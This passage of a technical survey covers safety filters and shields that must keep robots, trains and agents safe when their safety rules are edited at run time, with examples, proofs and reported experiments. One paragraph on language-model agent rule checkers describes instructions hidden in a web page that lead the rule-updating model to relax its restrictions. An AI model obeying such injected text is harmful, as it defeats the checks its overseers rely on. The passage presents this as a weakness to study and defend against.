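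Soundness depends on translating the new rule into G′ correctly as well as on computing Inv(G′). The translation is trivial for the train, because the rule is a single number. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that keeping a person safe may depend jointly on distance, force, temperature and the object the robot is carrying. If G′ includes only distance, a filter can be sound for G′ and still let the robot hurt someone.

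The fourth requirement is new, because with a fixed specification designers can spend hours computing a filter before the system starts. After an edit, the time available depends on the state and on what the system does while it waits. Suppose again that the line moves to 230 metres with the train at 0 metres and 20 m/s. Each second of coasting moves the stopping point 20 metres further, so the train can coast for 1.5 seconds. Its controller decides once per second, so the new filter has to be ready for the second decision. If the train accelerates while it waits, even the second decision is too late. If it brakes fully, its stopping point stays at 200 metres, and a late filter only delays the train.

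Some systems can't wait safely by braking. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* gives the example of a robot carrying a hot drink, which it may spill if it stops abruptly. The aircraft on the grid can't stop at all. If its new filter arrives one turn late, the old one may already have sent it back into column A.

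## Recomputing the safe set exactly after an edit

The simplest response to an edit is to rerun the whole computation with G′ in place of G. For a finite model, this takes time proportional to the number of transitions if the procedure counts each state's remaining safe actions instead of making full passes. Whenever it deletes a state, it follows the transitions into that state backwards and removes every action that might lead there. If a state's count drops to zero, it deletes that state too. It follows each transition at most once. *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011) cites the same linear bound for the mirror image of this problem, in which a player tries to force the game into a target set. It also notes that the problem is PTIME-complete, which suggests that using many processors would not help much in the worst case.

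Recomputing the safe set in linear time can still be slow because the model is large. Corsi and colleagues test their method on a simulated robot with only three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. Their coarsest grid divides these into about 8,400 cells. The robot has five speeds and 17 turning rates, so there are more than 700,000 combinations of cell and action, and each may lead to several cells.

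Computing every filter in advance isn't feasible either. If each of n rules can be on or off, there are 2ⁿ possible specifications, and each needs its own filter. Ten rules require 1,024 filters. The robot has 400 rules on its coarsest grid, so it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ filters, a number with 121 digits.

### Restarting after a tightening

When an edit tightens the specification, the old result can shorten the new computation. The passes can start from Inv(G) ∩ G′, the old invariant set minus the newly forbidden states, and still end at exactly Inv(G′).

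The passes always end at the largest invariant set inside their starting set. Because the edit tightens the specification, Inv(G′) lies inside both Inv(G) and G′, so the starting set contains it. No subset of G′ contains a larger invariant set, so the passes end at Inv(G′). The same argument works for any starting set that contains Inv(G′) and lies inside G′.

Restarting from Inv(G) saves work in the cart example from the first section. The specification there permits cells 0 to 4, and 13 of the 20 permitted states are in Inv(G). If an edit forbids cell 4, a fresh computation starts with 16 states and deletes six of them in two passes. A restart begins with the 11 states of Inv(G) that lie in cells 0 to 3. It deletes only one, cell 2 at speed 2, because braking from there may carry the cart into cell 4. Both computations end with the same ten states.

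If the filter also keeps its counts of safe actions, a whole series of tightenings takes little more work than one computation, because deleted states never return and the procedure follows each transition at most once over the series. But a single edit can require most of that work, so the system may have to wait much longer than average for that edit.

Cano and colleagues give some evidence of how much time a restart saves. Their specification is fixed, but their algorithm builds it up in stages, limiting position first, then speed, acceleration and jerk. Each stage keeps only the histories whose most recent part was safe at the previous stage, and only the actions that were safe there. They prove that this pruning doesn't change the final shield. In one simulated car task, the earlier stages removed about 90% of the candidates, and the computation took 19 seconds, compared with 48 for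 the direct method. In another, it took 24 seconds, while the direct method exceeded the 60-second limit.

Where the earlier stages removed little, the gain was small or negative. Two tasks took longer in stages, 3.9 seconds instead of 3.7 and 6.5 instead of 5.4. Stages are also only roughly comparable to edits, because each stage adds another past position to the state. Even so, restarting from the old result after an edit should likewise save time when the old specification already excludes most of what the new one will exclude.

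### Restarting after a loosening

When an edit loosens the specification, the old invariant set is too small to start from, because states that the earlier computation deleted may have to return. Suppose the cart's specification now also permits cell 5. If the computation restarts from the 13 states of Inv(G) plus the four states in cell 5, its passes delete cell 5 at speeds 2 and 3 and end with 15 states, two fewer than the correct 17.

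One of the missing states is cell 3 at speed 2. It was unsafe under the old specification because braking might carry the cart into cell 5, but the new specification allows the cart to stop in cell 5. The other missing state is cell 0 at speed 3, which was unsafe only because it could lead to cell 3 at speed 2. Passes only delete states, so they cannot restore either one.

| Edit | Starting set | States at the start | States at the end | Correct number |
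|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 forbidden | G′ | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Cell 4 forbidden | Inv(G) ∩ G′ | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Cell 5 permitted | G′ | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| Cell 5 permitted | Inv(G) and cell 5 | 17 | 15 | 17 |

The incomplete result is safe, since it is an invariant set inside G′. It just forbids more than necessary.

Growing the old set instead of shrinking a larger one doesn't work either. This would mean repeatedly adding any state with an action that is certain to lead into the set so far. It would add nothing in the cart example, because a cart in cell 5 can stay there forever but can never get back to the old set, and the other returning states depend on cell 5.

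An exact restart has to put doubtful states back before pruning, but it needs to restore only the deleted states from which some route reaches a newly permitted state without passing through Inv(G). If every such route passed through Inv(G), the agent could switch to the old filter on arrival there, so the state would have been safe before the edit. States in Inv(G) need no check, because a loosening cannot make them unsafe. For the cart, this leaves 11 of the 24 states to examine. In a large building, reopening one corridor would not affect a state in which the robot is about to hit a wall at the other end.

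Chatterjee and Henzinger give an algorithm, with a bound on its running time, for Büchi games, in which a player must visit certain positions infinitely often. Safety is the special case in which every violation leads to a dead end and the agent must be outside the dead end infinitely often. In this case, the algorithm stores how many moves the agent can postpone the violation from each doomed state, which corresponds to the pass that deletes the state. Loosening the specification can only raise these numbers, so the algorithm starts from the old ones and raises them where needed. If a number exceeds the size of the game, the agent can avoid a violation forever, so the state is safe.

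The counting takes time because a number may have to rise one step at a time until it passes the limit, as it does for a cart standing in cell 5, which relies only on its own state. In a game with n vertices and m edges, a long series of loosenings takes on the order of n·m steps in total, or n per inserted edge on average, while a single fresh computation takes on the order of m. Actions count as vertices here, so m exceeds n by a factor of roughly the number of outcomes an action can have. If that number is ten, the bound implies a time saving only for edits that permit fewer than about ten additional states.

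The bound also requires that all edits go in the same direction. In a mixed series, the stored numbers can rise and fall repeatedly, so the total work is no longer bounded. *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) has the same restriction for a related class of games and leaves an efficient algorithm for mixed insertions and deletions as an open problem. *Dynamic Complexity of Parity Games with Bounded Tree-Width* (2016) allows both, for a class of games that includes safety games, but only on graphs with bounded tree-width, a measure of how closely a graph resembles a tree. Grids of positions do not qualify, because their tree-width grows with their side length.

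Sometimes the system can reuse a stored invariant set instead of computing a new one, for example when a dispatcher closes a stretch of track and later reopens it.

### Restarting with continuous states

The same asymmetry appears when positions and speeds are continuous. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard method for such systems, assigns each state a value equal to the smallest distance the system will reach from the forbidden region under the best control and the worst disturbance. States with a value of zero or less are unsafe. The computation normally starts with each state's current distance to the forbidden region and lowers the values until they stop changing.

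Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, start from the previous solution instead. They prove that the result is exact if no old value is below the correct new one, as is the case when the specification is tightened. From any other start, the result is guaranteed only to be cautious, since the values may get stuck too low and safe states then count as unsafe. In their examples, one overly cautious start still reached the exact solution, while another, which they call somewhat unrealistic, ended with every state marked unsafe.

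Restarting was a modest 1.6 times as fast as the standard computation in their examples, which included a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. The quadcopter's mass and disturbances changed rather than its specification, although the theorems cover both kinds of change. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses the same restart when obstacles, disturbances or model parameters change.

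The direction of the edit also determines whether the system can use an unfinished result. According to *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), if the starting set lies inside the true safe set, so does every intermediate set. A loosening meets this condition, so an interrupted computation never labels a state outside the true safe set as safe. After a tightening, the starting set may contain states outside the true safe set, and some of them may remain until the computation finishes.

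### One filter per rule

Corsi and colleagues divide the work between design time and run time. They assume that the designers can list all the rules that might ever apply, each of the form "never leave Gᵢ". The specification in force at any moment is some combination of these rules. Before the system starts, the method computes the maximally permissive filter for each rule on its own, so n rules require n computations instead of 2ⁿ. When the specification changes, it combines the filters of the rules now in force in two steps:

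1. In each state, permit only the actions that all of these filters permit. The result is called the product of the filters.
2. Delete the states in which the product permits no action, strike out the actions that might lead to them, and repeat until no blocking state remains.

The paper's example with seven states, a to g, shows that the product alone is not enough. One rule forbids only g, and the other forbids only f. The agent has two actions, and there are no disturbances. In state e, each rule's filter permits only one action, and the two actions differ. The product therefore permits none, although neither filter alone ever leaves the agent without an action. The second step deletes e so that the agent no longer enters it.

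A railway junction produces the same conflict. Suppose the track divides at 210 metres, the agent chooses the branch, and both branches are long and clear. One rule closes the left branch and the other closes the right. With either rule alone, the train can approach the junction at any speed and take the open branch. With both in force, it has to stop before the junction, but the product still lets it accelerate until it gets there and only then blocks it. The second step works backwards from the junction and deletes every state in which the train can no longer stop in time. At 20 m/s, it deletes all positions beyond 10 metres.

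Corsi and colleagues prove that the two steps give exactly the maximally permissive filter for the combination of two rules, G and H. A filter that never blocks and permits only actions in the product keeps the system in both G and H, because each action is safe under both rules. Conversely, any filter that never blocks and is safe for the combination is also safe for each rule separately, so each rule's maximally permissive filter permits everything that such a filter permits, and so does the product. The second step computes the largest part of the product that never blocks, which is therefore the maximally permissive filter for the combination.

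The second step reuses the standard algorithm. It adds an artificial forbidden state, redirects to it every action that the product forbids, and computes the invariant set. This is faster than starting from the original model because the computation can skip the redirected transitions, so each pass has fewer transitions to examine. The number of passes also tends to fall.

When an edit adds a rule H to a specification G, the method in effect starts from Inv(G) ∩ Inv(H). This is at least as good as restarting from Inv(G) ∩ H, because the consequences of H alone are already known. The advantage is larger when an edit removes a rule. The method then combines the filters of the remaining rules and doesn't have to restore any deleted states, because the stored filters never change. An edit that swaps one rule for another needs no special treatment.

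How much time composition saves depends on how the rules interact, and in the worst case it is no faster than recomputing the safe set from scratch. At the junction, neither filter excludes any approaching train, so the online step has to do the whole braking calculation.

*Follow the STARs* uses a similar composition for specifications that also require progress. It represents each objective by a template that lists actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the states that offer them. When a new objective arrives, an algorithm merges its template with the existing ones and resolves any conflicts. The guarantee carries over only if the system can meet all the objectives together from its state at that moment. *Follow the STARs* describes this as common for robots that can retrace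 their steps, but its argument covers new destinations, not new prohibitions. After a new prohibition, the system may be unable to retrace its steps in time, as when a train is already too close to a new line.

### The robot experiment

In Corsi and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained by reinforcement learning steers a robot towards a goal among stationary obstacles. The policy has access to the whole map, but the shield has access only to a square that extends one unit from the robot in each direction. Each grid cell in this square has its own rule forbidding the robot to enter it, which is in force when an obstacle covers the cell. Because the square moves with the robot, obstacles shift from cell to cell within it, and nearly every step brings a mixed edit.

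The table gives the time taken to build the finite model and compute the filters for all the rules on each of the three grids tested. Both steps happen before the robot starts.

| Cell size (position, heading) | Building the model | Computing the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 rad | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 rad | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 rad | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

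The finest grid has about 4.2 times as many cells as the coarsest, and building the model took 4.4 times as long. Computing the filters took more than nine times as long, because the finest grid also has more rules, about 1,100 instead of 400.

For the online part, they generated 70 random navigation problems and measured the average computation time per step. Composition took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on a personal computer. It was almost always faster than recomputing the shield from scratch, up to five times faster, and the advantage grew as the grid became finer. Both methods kept the robot safe, as the theory requires.

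The fivefold speedup is the best case, and it is measured against a fresh computation, not the kind of restart that works after a tightening. The absolute times matter more for safety. The robot's model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a computation of a few seconds lasts for dozens of steps. At its top speed of 0.4 units per second, the robot could reach the edge of its visible square in 2.5 seconds. In this experiment, the old shield remains safe during the delay because it treats everything outside the square as forbidden and the obstacles don't move. But a delay of a few seconds can be dangerous if a dispatcher forbids ground that the old shield permits. An average time per step also doesn't limit how long the slowest step can take.

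The method is also limited by its list of rules. Because every cell has its own rule, the robot's shield can represent any arrangement of obstacles, but only at the resolution of the grid. A speed limit or any other requirement the designers add later would need its own rules. If no combination of the listed rules expresses an operator's order, the operator has to wait for a new filter.

The grid also makes the shields stricter than necessary, partly because a whole cell is forbidden if an obstacle touches any part of it. A finer grid makes them less strict but increases both computation times. In some runs the robot got stuck, a problem that Corsi and colleagues leave to future work.

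### Looking only a few steps ahead

A shield can avoid recomputing Inv(G′) by examining only the near future. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes such a method for agents that make decisions at intervals, such as a service robot choosing a direction at the end of a corridor. While the robot is still in the corridor, the shield builds a small model of the next k steps for each action available at the end, including all the moves other agents might make. It then computes the lowest achievable probability of violating the specification for each action, and blocks the action if this probability is too high compared with that of the safest action.

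After an edit, the shield uses the new specification in its next calculation. It has no stored invariant set to repair, so tightenings, loosenings and mixed edits all take the same amount of computation. The designers also do not have to list the rules in advance. The size of the small models depends on k and the number of nearby agents, not on the size of the whole environment.

Looking only k steps ahead weakens the guarantee. In a system without probabilities, it has the same effect as stopping the computation of Inv(G′) after k passes, so the shield may let the agent enter doomed states.

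Suppose an edit moves the line to 210 metres while the train is at 0 metres and moving at 20 m/s. The train is driven by a policy that prefers to coast, under a shield with a five-second horizon. Coasting for one second and then braking for four takes the train 92 metres further, so the shield permits coasting at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 metres. At 120 metres it permits only braking, but the train then needs 200 metres to stop and passes the line by 110 metres. With a horizon of 20 seconds, which is how long the train takes to stop, the shield would have required full braking from the start.

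*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this danger and recommends a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions. The train has one decision per second, so that advice would permit a horizon of two seconds. Braking time is the better guide, though a longer horizon makes the models larger.

The method also has no worst-case limit on its computation time, so it suits only agents that can wait or do something else harmless until the result is ready. Because it compares each action with the safest one available, it always permits at least one action, even in a state where every action is dangerous. This keeps the agent from blocking, but such a state can't be detected by checking whether any action is permitted.

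The predictive filter from the section on projection forbids safe actions, rather than permitting dangerous ones, when its horizon is too short. After an edit, however, the designers have to make sure that its terminal set is still invariant under the new specification.

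## Filters that take the specification as an input

When the scheduler moves the line, the train's controller does not need to recompute the invariant set. The condition x + v²/2B ≤ e describes that set for every value of e, so the controller only has to insert the new value. Designers can give other systems the same advantage by building one filter that takes the specification as an input, so that an edit changes the input but not the filter.

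One way to build such a filter is to add the specification to the state, as an extra variable that no action or disturbance can change, and compute one invariant set for the enlarged state. For the cart, the extra variable could be the last permitted cell, which is 3, 4 or 5. The enlarged model has 16 + 20 + 24 = 60 permitted states. Of these, 40 are safe, namely the 10, 13 and 17 states from the separate computations.

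The computation assumes that the extra variable stays constant, which is true between edits but not at the moment of an edit. The guarantee therefore still holds after an edit only if the current state is also safe under the new value. This is always the case when the edit loosens the specification, but the controller has to check the state when the edit tightens it.

### Proofs that cover every value of a parameter

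Feng and colleagues have an expert write the shield as a short program and prove it safe with a theorem prover. For the train, the expert proves

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

If Init holds at the start, then Safe holds after any number of rounds in which the controller takes a permitted action (Ctrl) and the train moves (Plant). Init is x + v²/2B ≤ e, and Safe is x ≤ e. Since e is arbitrary, one proof covers every position of the line. The proof follows the same steps as the safety and non-blocking theorems, but with formulas instead of a list of states.

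The framework also covers quantities that the system must measure, such as the train's true braking power. Measurements are noisy, so a bound based on them may be wrong. The designers set a budget for the total probability of error, and each new bound uses up part of it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and a bound may be wrong with probability one in a million. A bound based on a single measurement then needs a margin of about 0.48 m/s², while one based on the average of 25 measurements needs only about 0.10 m/s². The program must choose which measurements to average before it has access to their values. Otherwise, it could select the ones that make the brakes look strongest. Feng and colleagues prove that the system remains safe throughout with probability at least one minus the budget.

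The experiments covered four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions, with three random seeds each. The adaptive shield used measurements to relax its bounds, while the fixed shield kept its initial bounds. The table shows the average return after training and the number of crashes during unshielded training.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield | Crashes without shield |
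|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. In every task, the adaptive shield recovered more than half of the return lost with the fixed shield. Running the shield took at most 15% of the training time.

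The river task comes closest to a change in the specification, because the unknown quantity is part of the safety condition. The robot has to cross a bridge at night without knowing where it is, and can detect it only from nearby with its lamp on. Until the robot finds the bridge, the shield treats the whole river as forbidden. Finding it adds safe states, so the filter changes as it would if the specification were loosened.

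A tightening doesn't fit this scheme, because a new bound may only make the invariant more permissive. Suppose a designer declares e to be such a bound, meaning a length of track that the train is certain to have. Extending the line from 210 to 250 metres then counts as new knowledge. Shortening it back to 210 means that the 250-metre bound was false, although the proof depends on it. The shield would also keep using 250, because the program replaces a bound only with a more permissive one.

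If the designer instead treats e as a constant, the proof covers a tightening whenever the current state satisfies the invariant x + v²/2B ≤ e for the new e. The theorem applies from any starting state that satisfies the invariant, so the controller can check the inequality after each edit and, if it holds, treat the current state as a new start. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this use, but it follows from their proof, which holds for every e.

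The proof covers only the parameters in the program. If the operator wants to add a speed limit and the program has no variable for one, an expert has to extend the program and prove it again. For the four tasks, the expert had to prove 32 statements. The theorem prover needed little or no help with 27 of them, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. This is quick for a design project, but too slow for adding a parameter while a train is moving.

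### Value functions with a parameter

Writing a formula for the invariant set takes insight into the particular system. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) replace the formula with a neural network. They add the parameter to the state as an extra variable and apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the enlarged state. Doing this on a grid becomes impractical beyond about six variables, so they train the network on random states and parameter values, penalizing outputs that violate the equation a correct value function has to satisfy. In an example with two vehicles, training took 75 minutes, hardly longer than for a single fixed parameter value. After training, each edit takes one evaluation of the network.

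Borquez and colleagues simulate four examples, two of which change what the system has to achieve or avoid. In one, a rocket has to land on a platform that drifts at sea. The rocket with the conditioned controller followed the platform and landed on it, while the one with a fixed target missed. In the other, three vehicles have to keep certain distances from each other. The three distances are parameters, which, added to the nine state variables, give the problem 12 dimensions. Borquez and colleagues plot how the unsafe region grows with the distances, but the problem is far too large for grid methods, which could have confirmed the result.

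A third example shows what the filter does when a change makes the current state unsafe. One vehicle is trying to escape another when an engine failure halves its maximum turning rate. The failure changes the dynamics, but a severe tightening of the specification would have the same effect. With the conditioned filter, the vehicle began to evade at once and narrowly avoided a collision, but only because the engine recovered in time. With a filter that still assumed the full turning rate, it began to evade later and the vehicles collided.

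Borquez and colleagues say they give no formal guarantee for the learned sets. For the train, the exact value is the distance between its stopping point and the line. If the network's output is five metres too high, the filter can accept a state from which the train stops two metres past the line. A five-metre margin would prevent this, but the designers would have to know the network's largest error to choose that margin.

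### Spoken corrections

A parameter also limits people to the edits the designers foresaw. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets a person add a forbidden area by describing it, for example "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which matches text to images, draws a box around that area in the robot's camera image. The system projects the box onto the floor, adds it to the forbidden region and updates the value function, starting from the previous solution.

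Here the specification is an input to the vision-language model, but the filter still needs recomputing. The method only adds forbidden areas, so every edit tightens the specification. Herbert and colleagues proved that a restart gives the exact result for edits of this kind. However, the method has no step for withdrawing a command, so an area that the model marks by mistake stays forbidden.

The accuracy of the marked area depended on the wording. In a simulated home gym, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the size of the true one. With "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. The larger area leaves the robot less room to move, but the smaller one leaves part of the mat unprotected even if the filter works correctly.

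Santos and colleagues also varied the timing of the command, giving it 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the robot had set off. The update took three seconds. The robot avoided the mat after the 6- and 9-second commands. After the 12-second command, it could not avoid the mat completely, and the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible. A motion planner that received the same information but had no filter failed even with the 9-second command, because it could not turn the robot fast enough.

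The filter kept a real wheeled robot out of an area marked with caution tape. The trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a robot that drove straight through the tape. Once an update has finished, the filter keeps the robot out of the area that the vision-language model has marked, but that area is not guaranteed to be the one the person meant. Santos and colleagues leave the model's calibration to future work.

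### Forbidden outcomes specified by images

Some outcomes, such as a pile of sweets at one end of a table, are hard to mark on a floor plan. *AnySafe* lets the user specify the outcome to avoid with an image. It uses a world model, a neural network trained on recorded images and actions, which turns each image into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change that state. The filter consists of a value function and a fallback policy, which both take the current latent state and the latent state of the forbidden image as inputs. Both are trained entirely on the world model's predictions, with randomly chosen images from the recordings as the forbidden outcomes.

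The filter must also measure how closely the current situation resembles the forbidden one. Comparing raw latent states worked poorly, because two images can be alike in ways unrelated to safety. The researchers therefore trained a second network on labelled images to extract the features that matter, such as the positions of the objects. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the forbidden image exceeds a threshold.

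Conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the data, sets the threshold. It takes pairs of images that a person considers equivalent failures and chooses a threshold that most of them meet. For example, with 99 such pairs and a permitted error rate of 10%, it sorts the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 90th as the threshold. A new pair from the same source then meets the threshold with at least 90% probability.

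This guarantee applies to recognising a failure, not avoiding it. In the train example, it would mean that the filter reliably detects when the train has passed the line, but it wouldn't cover the braking distance. Avoidance depends on the value function, which isn't covered by the calibration. *AnySafe* assumes that this function's errors are small.

The first experiment suggests that they matter. A simulated car drives at a constant speed of 1 m/s and has to stay at least half a metre from a point specified by an image. The researchers calibrated the threshold to recognise 99.5% of failures. They then let the fallback policy drive from 250 starting states from which the car could still avoid the forbidden area. The table shows how often the car avoided it.

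| Filter | Share of runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Exact positions, any forbidden point | 98.8% |
| Images, any forbidden point (*AnySafe*) | 92.4% |
| Images, one fixed forbidden point | 90.8% |
| Images, any forbidden point, raw similarity | 83.6% |

The image-based filter, which takes any forbidden point as an input, performed no worse than a filter trained for one point. But both filters failed in more than 7% of the runs, even though every run had a safe solution.

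The user can also change the car's required distance from the point without retraining the filter. With thresholds calibrated for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. These are averages, so the car may have come closer than the required distance in individual runs.

In the second experiment, a person steered a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table with a brush. The researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 300 of which also had labels for the similarity measure. They then recorded 30 sweeps towards different forbidden areas and replayed them with the filter switched on. The sweets came too close to the forbidden area in fewer than 2% of cases. The researchers also trained three separate filters, each for one fixed area. When the forbidden image showed a place between two of these areas, only *AnySafe*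 detected the danger.

An edit can replace any forbidden image with any other, so tightenings, loosenings and mixed edits are equally easy. But the image has to resemble something in the recordings, and the filter takes only one image at a time. To forbid two outcomes, a designer could run the filter once for each and permit only actions that pass both checks. This may leave no permitted action, as with the product of two shields.

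### Written rules for a robot's movements

The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is nearby. In *CSF*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) work with humanoid robots whose movements come from a motion generator, a neural network that turns a command such as "Throw a forward punch" into a sequence of poses. Each safety rule describes an unsafe behaviour and whatever it could harm, such as a person, a child or an animal. A rule becomes active if the command resembles the unsafe behaviour or if the camera detects anything the rule protects.

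For each rule, the generator itself produces an example of the unsafe movement and a safe alternative. The filter then measures how far the planned movement x lies in the unsafe direction:

m(x) = −⟨x − x_safe, x_unsafe − x_safe⟩ / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖.

A movement violates the rule if m is negative. Real movements consist of many numbers, but two are enough here. If the safe example is (0, 0), the unsafe one is (2, 0) and the planned movement is (1, 1), then m = −1. The filter projects the movement onto the boundary at (0, 1), where m = 0.

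Yang and colleagues prove that this projection always has a solution, however many rules are active. All the rules share the same safe example, for which m is zero, so that example satisfies every rule. This prevents the blocking that occurs when separate filters conflict. Their implementation allows small violations to keep the calculation stable.

The proof covers only the number m. A planned movement of (0, 3) also has m = 0, so it passes the filter whatever it depicts. A strike that differs enough from the generator's own example might get through. At least with generators that separate the robot's pose from its path across the room, the filter corrects only the pose, so it wouldn't stop the robot from walking into someone.

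The researchers tested six rules on four generators, with 2,688 short movements in total. The filter reduced the rate of fast, outstretched limb movements, their measure of danger, by 90% on three generators and 80% on the fourth. It left 88% to 100% of harmless movements essentially unchanged or moved them closer to their safe alternative. The system activated the right rule in every unsafe case, but the researchers supplied the list of people and objects in the scene, so this result is little evidence of how well the system works with a camera. They also ran the complete system, with a camera, on a real robot. When a person came into view while the robot was punching at an object, the filter replaced the rest of the movement with a safe one.

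Adding or changing a rule requires generating new examples, which took less than a second on three of the generators. The fourth generates new ones for every movement, which increased the time for a four-second movement from 1.6 to 7.6 seconds.

### Rule checkers for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code, sending an email or transferring money. The agent acts through tool calls, which a rule checker can inspect before they run. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment, the system checks whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if it does, asks the user to confirm. The evaluation covers agents that execute code, agents that control a physical or simulated body, and self-driving vehicles.

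*Progent* (2025) checks each tool call against rules that permit or forbid it under certain conditions. When a rule blocks a call, the system can take a fallback action instead. A language model can write the rules for each task so that the agent gets only the permissions it needs. After a tool call, a language model can also check whether the result requires new permissions and, if so, edit the rules.

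These edits can take effect at the next tool call, because the checker has no invariant set to update. It can enforce a rule about anything it can read from the call, and it blocks every call that matches a rule. But it has no model of what happens afterwards, so it resembles a filter that checks only whether the next state is in G. Suppose a rule forbids taking a shop's website offline for more than an hour, and the agent starts a database update that takes the site offline for three hours and cannot be interrupted. If no rule mentions such updates, the checker permits the call, and no later action can prevent the violation.

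*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that *Progent* checks tool calls but not the text that the agent writes, and that its guarantee is only as good as the rules, which people can easily get wrong. Automatic edits to the rules add another risk. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, the language model that updates the rules may relax them and allow calls that were previously forbidden.

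Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, criticise programmable guardrails for checking individual inputs and outputs when harm often builds up over a whole conversation. In their system, a second model monitors the course of the conversation and can reject, regenerate or redirect the first model's replies. The rules are separate modules that designers can change without retraining the first model. They have used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils at school. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because social norms are hard to define precisely and the second model can misjudge the situation.

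### Breadth against strength

Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strictly it enforces what it covers. The table compares the filters described here on both.

| Method | What an edit can change | Delay after an edit | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Parameters in the proof | Evaluating a formula | Safety with a chosen probability, if the current state satisfies the new invariant |
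| Borquez and colleagues | Parameters within the trained range | One network evaluation | Nothing formal |
| Santos and colleagues | New forbidden areas that a camera can detect | 3 seconds in one test | Avoidance of the marked area, once the update has finished in time |
| *AnySafe* | Any outcome similar to a recorded image | Encoding one image | Recognition of most failures, but not their avoidance |
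| Yang and colleagues | Any behaviour that the generator can illustrate | Under 1 second on three generators | A limit on one measure of each planned movement |
| *AgentSpec* and *Progent* | Any condition on a tool call | None beyond the check itself | Blocking of calls that match a rule |

Filters that accept a wider range of specifications mostly give weaker guarantees. Guaranteeing that a system can keep obeying a new rule requires working out the consequences of every action under that rule. This is possible in advance if the rules differ only in a number, but not if a user may write any sentence as a rule. The broader filters therefore guarantee something easier to check, such as the similarity of two images or the wording of a tool call.

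Borquez and colleagues' method is an exception, because it accepts only a narrow range of edits and still has no guarantee. It lacks one because of the size of the systems. For a small system such as the cart, a table can store the exact invariant set for every parameter value, and the network is needed only when the table would be too large.

Update speed doesn't follow the pattern. The formula for the train is the fastest filter to update and has the strongest guarantee, because the expert did the work beforehand. Santos and colleagues' update is slower than switching images in *AnySafe*, but it gives more assurance that the robot will avoid the forbidden area. A filter can respond quickly to an edit only if it was prepared in advance, which limits the possible edits, or if it uses a simpler check, which weakens the guarantee.

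A designer can also combine a proven filter for a few parameters with a rule checker for everything else, provided the proven filter has priority, just as the safety mask has priority over the timetable rule.

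## When the new specification cannot take effect at once

No filter can make a train at 0 metres and 20 m/s obey an order to stop before 150 metres. More generally, in any system, no policy is certain to stay in G′ from a state outside Inv(G′).

For a finite model, the passes that compute Inv(G′) also show how soon a violation may come. If pass n deletes a state in G′, disturbances can force the system from that state out of G′ within n steps. When the first pass deletes a state, for each action some disturbance takes the system out of G′ in one step. When the second pass deletes a state, for each action some disturbance takes the system either out of G′ or to a state that the first pass deleted.

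This rules out a guarantee, but the outcome may still be good because the worst disturbances may not occur. The train, however, is certain to overrun because its motion involves no chance.

The system or its operator therefore has to give something up. There are four options.

| Response | What gives way | The train, with its line moved to 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The time at which the edit takes effect | Keeps its old line until it can obey the new one, which may be never |
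| Planned transition | That time, and sometimes the rules in between | Stops at 200 m, reverses to 150 m and then adopts the new line |
| Recovery | Compliance for a while | Overruns the new line by 50 m |
| Weakening | The new rule itself | Gets a line at 200 m instead |

The train cannot stop before 200 metres under any of the responses. The responses differ in what everyone else may assume in the meantime about the track beyond 150 metres.

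### Keeping the old filter for longer

The simplest response is to keep the old filter until the state is in Inv(G′), then switch. Corsi and colleagues do this with their robot, whose shield treats everything outside the visible square as forbidden.

This precaution alone does not make every switch possible. In their illustration, the robot can stay safe only through a manoeuvre that needs all the ground in its visible square. It takes the first step, the square shifts, and an obstacle comes into view. The new square has no room for the manoeuvre, so the new shield permits no action. The old shield still does, because the robot is on a path that it allowed. The handover algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

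1. Compute the filter for the new view.
2. If this filter permits an action in the robot's present state, switch to it.
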